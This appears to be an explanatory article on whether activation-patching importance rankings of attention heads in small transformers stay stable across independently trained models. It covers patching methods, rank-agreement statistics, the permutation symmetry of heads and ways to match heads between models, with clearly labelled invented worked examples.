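# Is the activation-patching importance of attention heads stable across independently trained small transformers?

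## What is an activation-patching ranking of attention heads?

An activation-patching ranking orders a transformer's attention heads by importance. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind current language models, and attention heads are the parallel units in them that carry information from one word of a text to another. Even a small transformer may have dozens of heads. A head's importance is how much the model's output changes when a researcher replaces that head's output with a different one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, use these rankings to find the few heads that matter for a particular behaviour.

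The ranking usually describes one trained model. Training the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights often produces a model that predicts text about equally well, but its attention heads may not rank in the same order. Whether they do depends a good deal on how one builds the ranking.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one number, a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability. The model keeps one vector (a list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred long in a small model) for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls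 this running sum the residual stream. Information passes between layers only through this stream.

A layer usually has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and some later studies of small transformers also leave the MLPs out.

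Each attention head does two separable calculations. In the query-key part, the head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that position, and the weights add up to one. "The head attends to a position" just means that this weight is large. In the value-output part, the head takes a value vector from each position, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result (after one more matrix multiplication) to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols, leaving out a scaling constant,

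$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, $h_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$, and training sets the four matrices $W$. The query-key part determines where information comes from. The value-output part determines what gets moved.

Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's heads, which textbooks tend to present as one stacked object, can equivalently be run independently and their outputs summed. This is why a researcher can replace one head's contribution and leave the other heads in the layer untouched. Researchers name a head by its layer and head numbers, such as layer 1, head 3. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the head number is arbitrary, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, but the layer number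 is not.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

The best-understood example of heads working together is predicting repeated text. If the input is "red fox blue owl red", a good guess for the next word is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and in small models they trace it to two heads in different layers.

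A previous-token head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the previous token and copies information about it forward. The residual stream at "fox" then records that the preceding word was "red". An induction head in the second layer computes a query at the final "red" that matches positions whose preceding word was "red". It attends to "fox" and copies it, which raises the logit for "fox". This requires two layers because the match relies on information that an earlier head has already moved.

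The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens appear, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Heads show this behavior to varying degrees along a continuum, with a clear subset far above chance. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, the induction heads used the output of a single first-layer head, and most heads took no part in any such combination.

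### Patching one head

To measure how much one of these heads matters, a researcher needs two prompts that differ in a chosen detail. The clean prompt might be "red fox blue owl red", with the answer "fox". Swapping the first "red" with "blue" gives the corrupted prompt, "blue fox red owl red", where the answer is "owl" because "owl" now follows the earlier "red". The researcher measures the model's output by the logit difference, which is the logit of "fox" minus the logit of "owl".

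*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. All numbers below are invented.

1. Clean run. The model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher saves the output of every head. The logit difference is 4.0, in favour of "fox".
2. Corrupted run. The model processes the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.0, in favour of "owl".
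3. Patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches layer 2, head 2, the researcher overwrites that head's output with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual. The logit difference comes out at 3.4.

The recovery score puts the result on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3.4 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.90$$

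A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that this one head's clean output fully restored the clean answer. Scores can fall outside that range.

Both heads in the pattern should score high here. The induction head copies "fox" to the final position. The previous-token head supplies the information that "red" came before "fox", and restoring that information is enough to make the induction head attend to "fox" again.

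A head's patching score always depends on the particular difference between the two prompts. Exchanging "fox" and "owl" instead gives "red owl blue fox red", and the correct answer again changes to "owl". The second position is the one that matters, and the word before it is now "red" in both prompts, so the previous-token head's signal there is the same and patching it does almost nothing. In an idealised model the head's score drops from near 1 to near 0, although the model still cannot continue the pattern without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point with a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two leaders, but misses the ones that determine that the answer is a country.

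### The reverse direction, and ablation

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether a head's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts one head's output from the corrupted run, to test whether the head's normal output is necessary. If this lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to −0.8, the head accounts for 4.8 of the 6.0 points between the two prompts, so its noising score is 0.80.

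Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as mirror images. Their argument is easiest to see with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other is still intact.

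The same thing happens with the fox and the owl if the corrupted prompt is five unrelated words, "cup hat pen key jar". Restoring the previous-token head's clean output no longer helps, because there is no "fox" in the prompt to copy. Restoring the induction head's output still helps, because that output already contains "fox". Noising identifies both heads, but a researcher who only denoised with this prompt pair would rank the previous-token head, which is half of the mechanism, near the bottom of the list.

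Ablation removes a head's signal without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda think mean ablation is slightly more principled, because zero isn't a natural "off" value for a head. They prefer noising and denoising to both, because ablation disturbs everything a head does on an input, relevant or not, and tends to push the model further from the activations it normally produces.

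These terms are still in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score answers by how much people would prefer them), uses noising by default and offers zero ablation for cases with no natural pair of prompts. The methods don't always rank the same heads highest, so a ranking is hard to interpret unless its author says which method produced it.

### From scores to a ranking

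Repeating the patched run for every head gives one score per head. Here are the scores for all the heads in an invented model with two layers of four heads each, using the original fox-and-owl prompts.

| Head | Logit difference after patch | Recovery score | Rank by score | Rank by size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 2 (induction) | 3.4 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1, head 3 (previous-token) | 2.8 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
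| Layer 2, head 3 | −0.8 | 0.20 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 2, head 4 | −1.1 | 0.15 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer 1, head 4 | −1.4 | 0.10 | 5 | 6 |
| Layer 1, head 1 | −1.7 | 0.05 | 6 | 7 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | −2.0 | 0.00 | 7 | 8 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | −3.5 | −0.25 | 8 | 3 |

The scores add up to 1.95 rather than 1 because the previous-token head acts through the induction head, so the two heads' scores largely measure the same effect. The scores therefore can't be read as shares of a total.

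Layer 2, head 1 pushes the output towards the wrong answer, so it is the least important head if the ranking counts the sign of the effect and the third most important if it ignores the sign. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ignore the sign and define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, measured by noising. One can also take absolute values before averaging over prompts. A head that adds 0.4 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.4 on the rest would then score 0.4 instead of 0.

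Averaging over many prompts also reduces the influence of quirks in individual prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, "John" is the more common token and gets a fixed logit bonus of about 1 over "Mary". The total logit difference is about 3. Averaging cancels the bonus if the prompts include the same sentence with the names swapped. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts when they ranked heads on this task.

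Each patch requires one run of the model, so patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. Small transformers run fast enough to make this practical. Nanda's attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all patches at once, is mainly for larger models and finer components.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Two statistics are enough for most comparisons. Spearman's correlation asks how well two complete orderings agree. Write down each head's rank in both lists, take the difference $d$, and (if there are no ties) compute

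$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Take the last two columns of the table. Layer 2, head 1 moves five places, five other heads move one place each, and the top two stay put. The squared differences sum to 25 + 5 = 30, so $\rho$ = 1 − 180/504, or about 0.64.

Top-*k* Jaccard overlap compares only the *k* highest-ranked heads from each list. It is the number of heads that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. For the same two columns with *k* = 3, the sets share two heads and contain four different heads in total, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. With *k* = 2 the overlap is 1. Unlike Spearman's correlation, the overlap does not average 0 for unrelated lists. For two random sets of three heads out of eight, the average is about 0.26.

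The two statistics can give very different results. If the top two of eight heads stay in place and the order of the other six is reversed, $\rho$ is 0.17 but the top-2 overlap is 1. If the top two heads instead swap places with the third and fourth, $\rho$ is 0.81 but the top-2 overlap is 0. The first case is more worrying in practice because, when most heads score close to zero on a task, small errors determine their order, and Spearman's correlation gives that meaningless order as much weight as the order at the top. Jaccard overlap avoids this problem but depends on the choice of *k*.

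Both calculations also assume that each head in one list has a known counterpart in the other, which is trivial within a single model but not between two separately trained models.

### Why one model is not enough

A previous-token head and the induction head it feeds form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the word for groups of connected neurons in image-recognition networks. They also proposed what is now called the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that several vision architectures contained detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They wrote that if the hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers could build something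 like a periodic table of features and reuse it from model to model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to choose a handful of important models to study.

Induction heads are probably the best case for universality in language models. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, ablating individual heads more than 50,000 times, and found that induction heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. This supports the claim that a *kind* of head recurs, but it is much weaker evidence about rankings, since one model might rely on a single strong induction head while another divides the same function among four.

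Researchers have less evidence about most other circuits. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, complain that the field rarely tests circuits on retrained copies of the same model, and ask whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same attention heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent account of which findings about one model should carry over to another. Patching scores from a single training run can't distinguish a circuit that is the way transformers solve a problem from one that is an accident of that run's starting weights.

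A second training run is informative only if we know what changed from the first. Training involves several random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data, and each is fixed by a number called the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and the composition of the data batches together. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A difference between two of these models could come from the weights, the data or both.

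In other studies, changing the seed doesn't change every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) but not the data shuffling, so the three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the initial weights and the data order both separately and together. With five 300-million-parameter models per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone therefore produced nearly as much variation in loss as both together. The same may not be true of attention heads, so a study that reports agreement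 "across seeds" should specify what the seeds controlled.

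## Why does a head's number mean nothing across separately trained models?

Suppose a researcher finds that layer 1, head 3 is the previous-token head in a small transformer, then retrains the model from new random weights. The retrained model may well have a previous-token head in layer 1 too, but it is as likely to be head 1, 2 or 4 as head 3, because the number only indicates where the code stores a head's weights.

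The simplest way to compare two models' rankings is to pair heads by layer and number, so that layer 1, head 1 in one model is matched with layer 1, head 1 in the other. Agreement measured this way, called index-level agreement, can be close to zero for two models that work in exactly the same way, and high for two models that have little in common except that their later layers matter more.

### Renumbering the heads leaves the model unchanged

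Take a layer with $H$ heads and write $h_i^{(k)}$ for what head $k$ adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out normalisation, the attention part of the layer computes

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{H} h_i^{(k)}$$

If four heads add (2, 0), (0, −1), (1, 3) and (0, 0) to a two-dimensional residual stream, their total is (3, 2) in any order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, make the same point in general form, that permuting the heads only reorders the terms of the sum. The MLP and all later layers receive only the total, so reordering the heads doesn't change the model's output on any text, a property called the permutation symmetry of attention heads.

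A head's four matrices have to move together if reordering the heads is to leave the model's function unchanged. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, describe a program that reads a network's code and works out which parts can be reordered. Their rule for heads is that the query, key and value matrices must move with the matching block of the output matrix. Swapping only the first three between heads 1 and 2 would send head 1's values through head 2's output matrix, and the model would compute something else. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that an earlier representation of attention, by Kofinas and colleagues, didn't record which head each coordinate belonged to, so it treated some reorderings that change the function as harmless.

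The four heads in a layer can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so a model with two such layers has 24 × 24 = 576 equivalent versions. Pythia-14m, the smallest Pythia model, has six layers of four heads and about 191 million versions. GPT-2 small has roughly 10<sup>104</sup>. All versions of a given model make identical predictions, apart from rounding error, and training produces one of them.

The symmetry holds only within a layer. Moved from layer 1 to layer 2, the previous-token head would write to the residual stream too late for an induction head in layer 2 to use its output.

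A head keeps its importance score when its number changes, because patching still replaces the same vector in the same sum. If layer 1, head 3 scores 0.80 and a programmer renumbers it as head 1, then head 1 scores 0.80. The renumbered model computes the same function with the same circuit, but its ranking by head number is different.

This problem also arises in model merging. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks tends to produce a much worse network than either, and Li and Shen consider symmetries of this kind a major reason. Averaging head 3 in one model with head 3 in another usually blends two unrelated heads.

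### Are there any other symmetries?

Each head also has an internal symmetry. If one doubles every query vector and halves every key vector, their dot products stay the same, so the head attends to the same positions. More generally, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix, provided one changes the key matrix to cancel it. The same is true of the value and output matrices. These changes of basis alter the head's internal vectors but not what it adds to the residual stream, so its patching score stays the same.

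*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves that head permutations and changes of basis inside each head are the only symmetries of multi-head attention for generic parameters, meaning all settings of the weights outside a negligible set of special cases. Tran, Vo and colleagues had already proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) that if two attention layers compute the same function, renumbering heads and changing bases can turn one into the other. Their theorem has two main conditions. The matrix products inside each head must have full rank, which roughly means that the head uses all the dimensions available to it, and no two heads in a layer may have the same query-key product, i.e. the same rule for where to attend.

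The second condition matters more for rankings. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that, without it, a head can be split into two heads that attend to the same positions, with a fraction $\alpha$ of the original output going to one and $1 - \alpha$ to the other. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, a 70/30 split produces two heads that add 0.7 and 0.3, while the layer's function stays the same. Unlike renumbering, which only reorders the scores, a split changes the scores themselves. An exact split has probability zero when the initial weights are random, but a near-split is much more plausible and would disturb a ranking in almost the same way.

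Position encodings, which mark the order of the tokens, can reduce the symmetry. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studies the two most common types. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each token before attention begins and leave the symmetries unchanged. Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out most changes of basis between queries and keys. The remaining changes rotate and rescale pairs of coordinates, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The heads can still be renumbered in any order, so rotary models are no easier to compare by head number than other models.

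These theorems cover a single attention layer. Deep models certainly have more symmetries, which span layers, but Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no complete list. For instance, in models that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step, Li and Shen rotate the whole residual stream and then undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from the stream. This changes every head's weights but doesn't reorder the heads or change their scores.

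Permutation symmetry alone is reason enough to distrust head numbers when comparing rankings. The uniqueness proofs show that if two attention layers compute the same function and meet certain conditions, every head in one matches exactly one head in the other. Independently trained models don't compute exactly the same function, so the proofs don't guarantee such a pairing, and researchers have to look for one by comparing what the heads do.

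### Why training doesn't fix the numbering

Symmetry makes the numbering random only if the heads in a layer also start out alike and the optimiser treats them alike. If the code gave head 1 larger initial weights than the other heads, for example, head 1 might become the induction head in every run, even though one could still renumber the finished model's heads freely.

"Alike" here means exchangeable. Random quantities are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Most code draws a transformer's initial weights independently from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that some initialisation schemes add constraints, such as making the weight vectors orthogonal, which leave the weights exchangeable but no longer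 independent.

To see why training preserves this, imagine two runs on the same batches in the same order. The second starts from the first run's initial weights, but with heads 1 and 3 swapped.

1. Before the first update, both models compute the same function, so they have the same loss on the first batch.
2. The gradient for head 1 in the first model is therefore the gradient for head 3 in the second, and vice versa. All the other gradients are equal.
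3. After the update, the second model is still the first model with heads 1 and 3 swapped.
4. Steps 1 to 3 apply to every later batch, so the two finished models also differ only by the swap.

The two starting points were equally probable, so the two finished models are equally probable too. A run in which head 1 becomes the previous-token head is exactly as likely as the same run with heads 1 and 3 swapped.

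Yi and colleagues prove this for plain gradient descent and say that the proof extends easily to other optimisers. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) concludes more generally that all permuted versions of a trained neural network are equally probable, and also considers random data order. Most transformers are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) has a lemma showing that if the weights and running averages are reordered together, an Adam step gives the same result in the new order. This still holds with AdamW's weight decay and with clipping of each gradient coordinate. It also holds with clipping of the gradient's overall size, because that multiplies every head's gradient by the same number.

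The theorem of Yi and colleagues doesn't directly cover a ranking of attention heads, for two reasons that are both easy to address. First, their transformer example has only one head per layer, but the theorem requires only that every permutation of the units leave the function unchanged, and attention heads meet that requirement. Second, their result about computed values assumes that each value depends on one unit's weights plus weights outside the group. A patching score also depends on the other heads in the layer, which keep running while the researcher patches one. However, they also quote a more basic theorem that does cover patching scores. Under that theorem, exchangeable quantities stay exchangeable after any calculation that commutes with reordering. Patching is such a calculation, because renumbering the heads renumbers the scores in the same way.

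So the trained scores of the heads in a layer are exchangeable, which implies that head 1 has the same expected score over training runs as head 2. Within any one model, the scores can still be unequal and dependent. One head might score 0.8 and its neighbours almost nothing, and when one head performs a function, the others may contribute less to it.

Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m track noun phrases. If someone retrained the model and layer 4 again had exactly two heads that did this, they could be any two of the layer's four heads. That makes six possible pairs, so the new pair would have the same numbers as the old one one time in six. The other five times, comparing heads by number would wrongly count the finding as at least a partial failure to replicate.

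### What index-level agreement measures instead

Exchangeability also determines what Spearman correlation to expect when pairing heads by number. The calculation below uses invented scores, not experimental results.

Let $r_k$ be the rank of head $k$ in model A and $s_k$ its rank in model B, where $k$ runs over all $n$ heads in all layers and $\bar r = (n+1)/2$ is the mean rank. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks:

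$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)(s_k - \bar r)}{n(n^2-1)/12}$$

The two models have independent initial weights, so the expected value of each product is the product of the expected values. (They share their architecture, data and test prompts, but none of these favours a particular head number.) And since the heads in a layer are exchangeable, the expected rank of any head is just the mean rank of its layer. Call this $m_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ in model A and $m'_\ell$ in model B. With $H$ heads per layer,

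$$E[\rho] = \frac{\sum_\ell H\,(m_\ell - \bar r)(m'_\ell - \bar r)}{n(n^2-1)/12}$$

If both models have the same layer mean ranks, the numerator becomes $\sum_\ell H (m_\ell - \bar r)^2$, which is the between-layer variation in ranks. The expected index-level correlation is then the between-layer share of the rank variance, and differences between heads in the same layer contribute nothing to it. If we rank only the heads of a single layer, $m_\ell$ equals $\bar r$ and the expected correlation is exactly zero.

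Suppose two models each have two layers of four heads. Both contain the same circuit, with one strong head in each layer, and both have the same set of scores.

| Layer | Scores | Ranks among all eight heads | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 2, 5, 6, 8 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.10, 0.07, 0.02 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3.75 |

The mean of all eight ranks is 4.5, so each layer's mean is 0.75 away from it. The between-layer variation is 8 × 0.75² = 4.5, and the total variation is 8 × 63/12 = 42. If a researcher pairs the heads by number, the expected Spearman correlation is therefore 4.5/42, or about 0.11, even though the two models have the same circuit, with the same scores in the same layers.

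The correlation for any one pair of models can vary widely with how their heads happen to be numbered. It is 1 if the numberings coincide and −0.76 if the order within each layer is reversed. Its standard deviation over random numberings is 0.36.

Top-*k* overlap is no better here. Each of the two strong heads has a one-in-four chance of having the same number in both models, so the expected top-2 Jaccard overlap is 0.19, compared with 0.18 for two unrelated rankings of eight heads.

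In a second pair of models, every head in layer 2 outranks every head in layer 1, and the order within each layer is random. The heads in layer 2 could be doing quite different things in the two models. Layer 2 holds ranks 1 to 4, with a mean of 2.5, and layer 1 holds ranks 5 to 8, with a mean of 6.5. Each mean is 2 away from the overall mean of 4.5, so the between-layer variation is 8 × 2² = 32. The total variation is 42, so the expected correlation between the two rankings is 32/42, or 0.76. It can't fall below 0.52, however the heads are numbered within each layer.

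So the pair with identical circuits scores 0.11, while the pair that may share only a depth pattern scores 0.76. A researcher who took these numbers at face value would wrongly conclude that the second pair's circuits are more similar.

The *expected* correlation is highest when the layers separate completely, so two independent models of this shape can have an expected correlation of at most 0.76. The general ceiling is $1 - (H^2-1)/(n^2-1)$, which is 0 for a one-layer model, 0.97 for a model with six layers of four heads, like Pythia-14m, and 0.99 for one the size of GPT-2 small. So in a deep model, a strong tendency for importance to rise or fall with depth can by itself produce a nearly perfect index-level correlation. The expected correlation can also be negative. In the eight-head example, it is −0.76 if importance is concentrated in layer 2 in one model and in layer 1 in the other.

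This changes what should count as the chance level, which is the agreement one expects from two models that share nothing the measure is meant to detect. For an index-level Spearman correlation over several layers, the chance level should be estimated by repeatedly shuffling the head numbers at random within each layer and recomputing the correlation, not assumed to be zero. But exchangeability implies that the real, unshuffled correlation is itself one more draw from this shuffled distribution. Even with a thousand pairs of models, a comparison by head number couldn't distinguish a shared circuit from a shared depth pattern, because the head numbers don't contain that information.

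The expected correlation of zero within each layer can still be used to check the assumptions. With one pair of models and one layer of four heads, the check is very weak because the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.58. But ten models give 45 pairs, and the standard deviation of their average correlation is only about 0.09. If the average within-layer correlation were 0.4, something would probably have given the head numbers a meaning.

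### What breaks or shrinks the symmetry

Kozyra and Bronstein's rule for exchanging heads requires the exchange to respect any fixed values attached to particular heads and any weights shared between parts of the model. Some architectures have such values or weights, and Trott also allows for exceptions in modified architectures. Even in a standard transformer, the way a study trains its models can give the head numbers a meaning.

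If two runs start from the same random weights and differ only in the order of the data, head 3 in one model starts out identical to head 3 in the other. The scores within each model are still exchangeable, but the two models are no longer independent, so we can't replace the expected product with the product of the expected values. The within-layer correlation can then be well above zero, depending on how much a head's starting weights determine its final role. One set of runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* varied only the data order, so those models share their initial weights.

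In some studies, the models share only part of their weights. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues took trained models, gave the first attention layer new random weights, and retrained only that layer. Head numbers are arbitrary in the retrained layer, but in every later layer, head 3 in one copy is the same head as head 3 in another. Matching heads by number across these models would probably give a high correlation in importance, but it would not show whether separate training runs produce the same circuit.

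A head's number does carry meaning across separately trained models that use ALiBi (attention with linear biases). This position encoding lowers a head's attention score for each token in proportion to how far back the token is. The slope is fixed before training and differs from head to head. With eight heads, the usual slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten positions back, the penalty in the first head is 5, which cuts that token's weight relative to the current one by a factor of about 150. In the last head the penalty is 0.04, which has almost no effect. In every training run, previous-token heads should appear mostly among the steep slopes, and heads that look far back mostly among the shallow ones. Two independently trained models can therefore agree by head number, because each number has the same slope in both.

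**Grouped-query attention.** To save memory, many recent language models let several heads share one set of keys and values. Reordering the heads within a group or swapping whole groups leaves the model's output unchanged, but moving a single head to another group changes the keys and values it uses. With eight heads in two groups of four, this leaves 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders. Every head can still end up in every position, so all heads in the layer have the same expected rank, and the expected within-layer correlation is still zero. But the correlations for individual pairs of models can vary much more. If all the important heads tend to fall in one group, that group will be in the same position in about half of all pairs, giving correlations around 0.76, and in opposite positions in the rest, giving correlations around −0.76. A study with only two or three models could easily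 mistake one of these correlations for a real effect.

Google's T5 model learns a set of position biases for each head number and uses the same biases in every layer. This links head 3 in layer 1 to head 3 in layer 2, so any renumbering must be the same in every layer. For two layers of four heads, this reduces the number of equivalent orders from 576 to 24. Because the biases start out alike and are learned, no head number has an advantage, and the expected within-layer correlation remains zero. However, the layers no longer give independent evidence, because if two models' numbering happens to coincide in one layer, it coincides in all of them.

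| Feature | Which renumberings remain | Expected within-layer correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, independent initial weights | Any order within each layer | 0 |
| Shared initial weights | Any order, if one renumbers both models together | Can be above 0 |
| ALiBi slopes | None | Can be above 0 |
| Grouped-query attention | Within groups, and whole groups | 0, but possibly with a wider spread |
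| Biases shared across layers | The same order in every layer | 0, but the layers are linked |

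## How can heads be compared across models when their numbers are arbitrary?

Researchers can compare quantities that don't depend on how the heads are numbered, such as each layer's total importance. In the shared-circuit example above, the scores add up to 0.69 in layer 1 and 0.99 in layer 2, whatever order the heads come in. Two models with similar totals rely on the same depths for the task, but not necessarily on similar heads, because 0.69 could come from one strong head or four middling ones. A head that scores 0.5 also cancels one that scores −0.5, unless the researcher takes absolute values first. A two-layer model has only two totals to rank, so unless there are ties, the rank correlation between two such models is always 1 or −1.

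Comparing individual heads requires a rule for pairing them.

### Sorting heads by importance is circular

The most obvious rule is to pair heads by importance rank within each layer, the top head with the top head, the second with the second, and so on. This doesn't depend on the numbering either, but it uses the scores both to choose the pairs and to measure how well they agree, so the two orders within any single layer match perfectly by construction.

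Across several layers the agreement is no longer perfect, but it is still large, even when the scores are pure noise. The arithmetic below is an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. Suppose two models each have two layers of four heads, and every head gets a random score.

1. Each layer holds four random ranks out of the ranks 1 to 8.
2. If one draws $H$ different numbers at random from 1 to $n$, the $i$-th smallest averages $i(n+1)/(H+1)$. With $n = 8$ and $H = 4$, the sorted ranks in each layer average 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2.
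3. As before, independence lets us multiply the averages, which lie 2.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.7 away from the overall mean of 4.5. The squares add up to 16.2 per layer, or 32.4 for both layers.
4. The total variation of eight ranks is 42, as before.

$$E[\rho] = \frac{2\,(2.7^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^2 + 2.7^2)}{42} = \frac{32.4}{42} \approx 0.77$$

So two unrelated models have an expected correlation of 0.77 after sorting. The general formula is $\frac{(n+1)(H-1)}{(n-1)(H+1)}$, which gives 0.65 for six layers of four heads and 0.86 for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

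Sorted scores show whether importance in a given layer is concentrated in one head or spread over several, but they can't establish that the top heads in two models do the same thing.

### Pairing each head with its most similar counterpart

To avoid the circularity, heads have to be paired by something other than importance. Bali and colleagues compare attention patterns. They run the models on the same 100 prompts and write each head's attention weights as a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to. Rows and columns correspond to tokens, so the matrices are comparable between models. For each head in one model, they compute the cosine similarity with every head in the same layer of another model, where 1 means the two matrices are proportional and 0 means they don't overlap. They average each pair's similarity over the prompts and keep the highest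 average. The head's stability is the mean of these best matches over all the other training runs. Bali and colleagues use this to measure how similar heads are, but the same procedure could also pair heads for comparing importance.

Renumbering the heads leaves the measure unchanged, and they argue that this removes the need for one-to-one matching. But best-match pairing has two other problems.

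If each head is paired with its best match in another model, several heads can be paired with the same one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared image-recognition networks trained from different random weights, pairing their units by best match and also one-to-one. The two methods chose the same partner for most units. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces and another only five, leaving the sixth filter without a counterpart. Best-match pairing would hide this by using one of the five twice. In an importance comparison, a reused head's score counts more than once and some other head's score is left out.

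Best-match pairing can give two units the same partner, but this may hardly matter when there are thousands of units. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break another network's activations down into many learned features, and researchers often compare the features of autoencoders trained from different seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that best-match and one-to-one pairing produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that when a feature scored higher under best-match pairing, its partner was already paired with another feature. Sharing matters more in a layer of four heads, where giving two heads the same partner leaves a quarter of the layer unmatched.

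The other problem is that best-match similarity rises with the number of candidates, even if none of them is a true counterpart. Suppose unrelated heads have similarities that average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a bell-shaped distribution. The best of 4 candidates will average about 0.40, the best of 8 about 0.44, and the best of 16 about 0.48. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a bound for a related case, in which researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. With $M$ comparisons between unrelated networks, the expected maximum is at most

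$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $C$ is a constant. Deeper networks can therefore look more alike just because there are more pairs of layers to search. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across all layers, similarity went up slightly, which they put down to "the larger candidate pool". The same effect makes it risky to compare raw stability between their 8-head and 16-head models.

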